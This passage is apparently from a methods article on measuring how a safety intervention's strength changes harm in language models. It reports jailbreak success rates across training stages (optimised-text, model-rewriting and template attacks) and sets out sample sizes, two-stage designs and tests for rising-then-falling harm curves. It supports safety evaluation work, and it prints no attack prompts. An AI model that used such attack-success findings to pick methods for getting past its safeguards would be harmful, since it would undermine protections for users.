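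Attacks on language models have no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget, because an attacker can usually write anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a set of testing tools, records measures of effort such as the number of queries and the time taken. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot attack success against the computation an attacker uses. They tested Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, after each of four stages of training, with 200 harmful requests and up to ten queries for each. The table gives success rates for three classes of attack.

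| Latest training stage | Optimised text | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was safest after supervised fine-tuning, and at every later stage it was at least as safe as after pretraining alone. The stages use different kinds of training, so they aren't different strengths of one intervention. The researchers ran each attack with ten random seeds (numbers that set a program's random choices) but had only one trained model per stage.

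The same study shows why evaluators need more than one class of attack. Safety-focused reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut the success rate of rewriting attacks from 98% to 75% but raised that of attacks with optimised text from 36% to 67%. Taken alone, the results for optimised attacks satisfy claim A, but two points are too few to test claim B.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an intervention raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 4% to 8%, and that attempts are independent. With ten attempts per request, attack success rises from 34% to 57%. With 100 attempts, it is above 98% with or without the intervention, so the difference nearly disappears. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) suggests reporting how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a chosen success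 rate, such as 90%, and estimates that number from smaller tests. Its method underestimates attack success more often than it overestimates it.

Weak attacks can also make a defence look more effective than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that adversarial training seemed to cut attack success much more when the attacker's search was small than when it was large. Evaluators should therefore test each level of the intervention against both weak and strong attacks. They should also use prompts that resemble the training data, since those can bring out misbehaviour that ordinary prompts do not.

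Eight doses, three attack strengths and two kinds of prompt make 48 combinations. An evaluator who can't run them all could test every dose with ordinary prompts and one strong attack, then test the other combinations only at zero, the dose that looked most suspicious and the full dose.

The results should include the harm rate for each question as well as the average, because peaks on individual questions, like those in the experiments that diluted insecure code, can disappear in the average. If average harm over ten questions rises from 4% to 8%, harm may have doubled on every question, or it may have risen from 4% to 44% on one and stayed the same on the rest, and these two patterns call for different remedies.

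### How many answers to collect

Small tests are a common weakness in this field. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Evaluators can calculate how many answers they need before they start. To tell a harm rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the number of answers at each dose is approximately

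n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ depends on how often the evaluator will accept a false alarm, and z₂ on how often the test should detect a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. If the rates are 4% and 8%, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.04² ≈ 550

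That is enough to compare one dose with zero. If an evaluator compares seven doses with zero, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can approach 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each is tested at about the 0.7% level. This raises z₁ to 2.69 and n to about 870. Including the baseline, the sweep needs about 7,000 answers.

A two-stage design requires fewer answers. In the first stage, the evaluator collects 200 answers at each of the eight doses and picks the two nonzero doses with the most harm. In the second, the evaluator collects 750 new answers at each of those two doses and at zero, then compares the two doses with zero.

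| Design | Doses tested | Answers per dose | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose against zero | 2 | 550 | 1,100 |
| Seven doses against zero | 8 | 870 | 6,960 |
| Two stages | 8, then 3 | 200, then 750 | 3,850 |

The two-stage design needs 45% fewer answers than the full sweep and has about the same power. Suppose one dose has a harm rate of 8% and the others have 4%. The harmful dose will be among the two worst in the first stage about 94% of the time. If it is, 750 answers give an 85% chance of confirming it, after correcting for two comparisons. The overall chance of confirming it is therefore about 80%. The evaluator could add a new dose between the coarse ones to locate the peak more precisely. This would take about 820 answers at each of the four doses in the second stage, and 4,900 in total.

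The second stage needs fresh data because the first picks out doses that look bad partly by chance. If the true harm rate is 4% at every dose and each dose is tested with 200 answers, the worst of seven doses will still show a rate of about 6% on average. Reusing those answers in the second stage would keep this upward bias, while new answers would avoid it.

These numbers apply when the answers are independent. Ten answers to each of 55 prompts usually provide less information than one answer to each of 550 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

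If the intervention involves training, the evaluator also needs to train several models at each dose, using different random seeds. Suppose the true harm rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the evaluator trains three models at each of two doses. Even with unlimited answers from every model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A difference of 4 points is then about 2.4 standard errors, short of the 2.8 that a t-test on six models requires for significance. Training more models at each dose would reduce the standard error. Steering doesn't have this problem if the evaluator wants to know about only one particular model, because steering doesn't change the model's weights.

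### Testing for a change of direction

A curve can seem to rise and fall purely by chance. To check for this, the evaluator can compare a free fit, which gives each dose its own harm rate, with the best fit that moves in only one direction (isotonic regression). Suppose harm rates at zero, low, medium and high doses are 4%, 8%, 5% and 2%, with equal numbers of answers at each. The best fit that never rises is 6%, 6%, 5% and 2%, and the best fit that never falls is 4%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The evaluator can then simulate many sweeps from each one-directional fit and see how often the free fit improves on it by as much as it did in the real data.

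If neither one-directional fit is good enough, the curve changes direction somewhere. This test doesn't assume an exact shape for the curve, but it can't distinguish a peak in harm, as in claim B, from a dip, as in over-application, where a middle dose is safest.

Another approach is to fit a simple curve and look at its slope at each end. Researchers often fit a quadratic,

H(d) = a + bd + cd²

and report a U shape, or an upside-down U, if c is significant and the turning point falls within the data. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, showed that this isn't enough, because the turning point may lie too close to the end of the data to be reliable. For a peak in harm, their test requires the slope b + 2cd to be significantly positive at the lowest dose and significantly negative at the highest.

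Their example tests whether inequality rises and then falls as national income increases, using 232 observations from 29 countries. The usual test gave strong evidence that it does, with t-values of 2.77 and 2.89. The slope at the high-income end had a t-value of only 1.85, so the evidence for a fall was much weaker, but still significant at the 5% level (p = 0.033). The method also works for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is harmful, if the sample is large.

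The U-test depends on choosing the right kind of curve. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, argues that fitting a quadratic can show a reversal where none exists, and in some realistic cases does so every time. Lind and Mehlum's version has the same fault, he argues, if the true relationship isn't quadratic. This error is especially likely when the true curve rises steeply and then levels off, because a quadratic can't stay flat. Simonsohn's *Bending Over Backwards* (2025) gives an example from a study of 188 workers, which reported that creativity peaked at moderate use of AI. The apparent fall at high use came from a steep rise among people who used AI very little. When Simonsohn removed those people from the data, the fall disappeared.

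An intervention with a side effect and no benefit can also make harm rise and then level off, as in the earlier invented curve 0.20 + 0.087(1 − e^(−10d)). A quadratic fitted to that curve at seven evenly spaced doses from 0 to 3 peaks at 0.299 near d = 1.95, then falls to 0.277 at d = 3. With enough data, the U-test would confirm this false peak. A developer might then increase the dose, expecting less harm.

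Simonsohn's two-lines test avoids the problem by fitting separate straight lines to the low and high doses. It finds a peak only if the first line rises, the second falls, and both slopes are significant. The lines don't need to match the curve's true shape, since each measures only the average slope over its range. On the invented curve, the line for high doses would be almost flat, so the test should find no reversal.

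The difficulty is deciding where to divide the data. The test's *twolines* software fits a smooth curve, finds its most extreme point away from the ends, and then adjusts the dividing point to give the weaker line more statistical power. Simonsohn found that forcing the lines to meet can produce many false positives, and that using three lines makes real reversals harder to detect. The test also needs standard errors that allow for different amounts of noise at different doses, because a harm rate near 50% varies more by chance than one near zero.

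The two-lines test can show that harm tends to rise over low doses and fall over high ones, but it doesn't locate the peak precisely. It can also miss a narrow peak if harm changes little on average on either side, and it needs several doses in each range.

A direct comparison is easier to interpret when there are only a few doses. After the first stage suggests a peak, the evaluator uses fresh data to test whether harm at the peak is higher than at zero and higher than at the full dose. The comparison with zero tests claim A. Claim B requires both differences to be significant.

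### Cost, unrealistic doses and false alarms

The most obvious objection to a dose sweep is the computing time it needs. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, running one of the faster attacks on one model with one seed took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor. Attacks with optimised text took 3 to 10 hours. Eight doses with ten seeds would take 40 to 80 hours for each faster attack and 240 to 800 hours for the optimised-text attack. A company that trains its own models can manage this, but a small research group may not be able to. Training new models for each dose can take far longer, so it makes sense to screen checkpoints first and save complete runs for the suspicious doses.

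Critics may also object that nobody would deploy some of the doses. Very high steering strengths, for example, can make a model write nonsense. Xenos and colleagues count a steering result only if scores for fluency and following the prompt both exceed 85%. Evaluators could use a similar limit to set the end of the practical range. They should still report the harm at every strength within that range, because the result at the best setting doesn't show how much harm occurs at nearby settings. A fall in harm beyond the limit shouldn't count as support for claim B if the model is safer only because its answers are useless.

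In practice, a model may receive only a very low dose of a safety intervention because its developer stops training early to save money. A customer's fine-tuning may also remove part of a full dose. The resulting model may differ from one that was only given a small dose, so evaluators should test both.

Testing more doses and questions produces more false alarms. Comparing seven doses with zero on each of eight questions makes 56 comparisons, and about three will be significant at the 5% level even if the intervention does nothing. Evaluators can treat significant results as leads and retest them with new data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends registering test plans in advance and keeping null results, because successful attacks and large effects are more likely to be published. For a dose sweep, the plan should list the doses, the main measure of harm and the rule for choosing which doses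 go to the second stage.

A sweep can also miss real harm. With 200 answers per dose and a baseline of 4% harmful answers, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reaches about 11.5%. An evaluator who finds no peak should report the smallest rise the test could reliably detect and the widest gap between tested doses, since a narrow peak could lie inside that gap.
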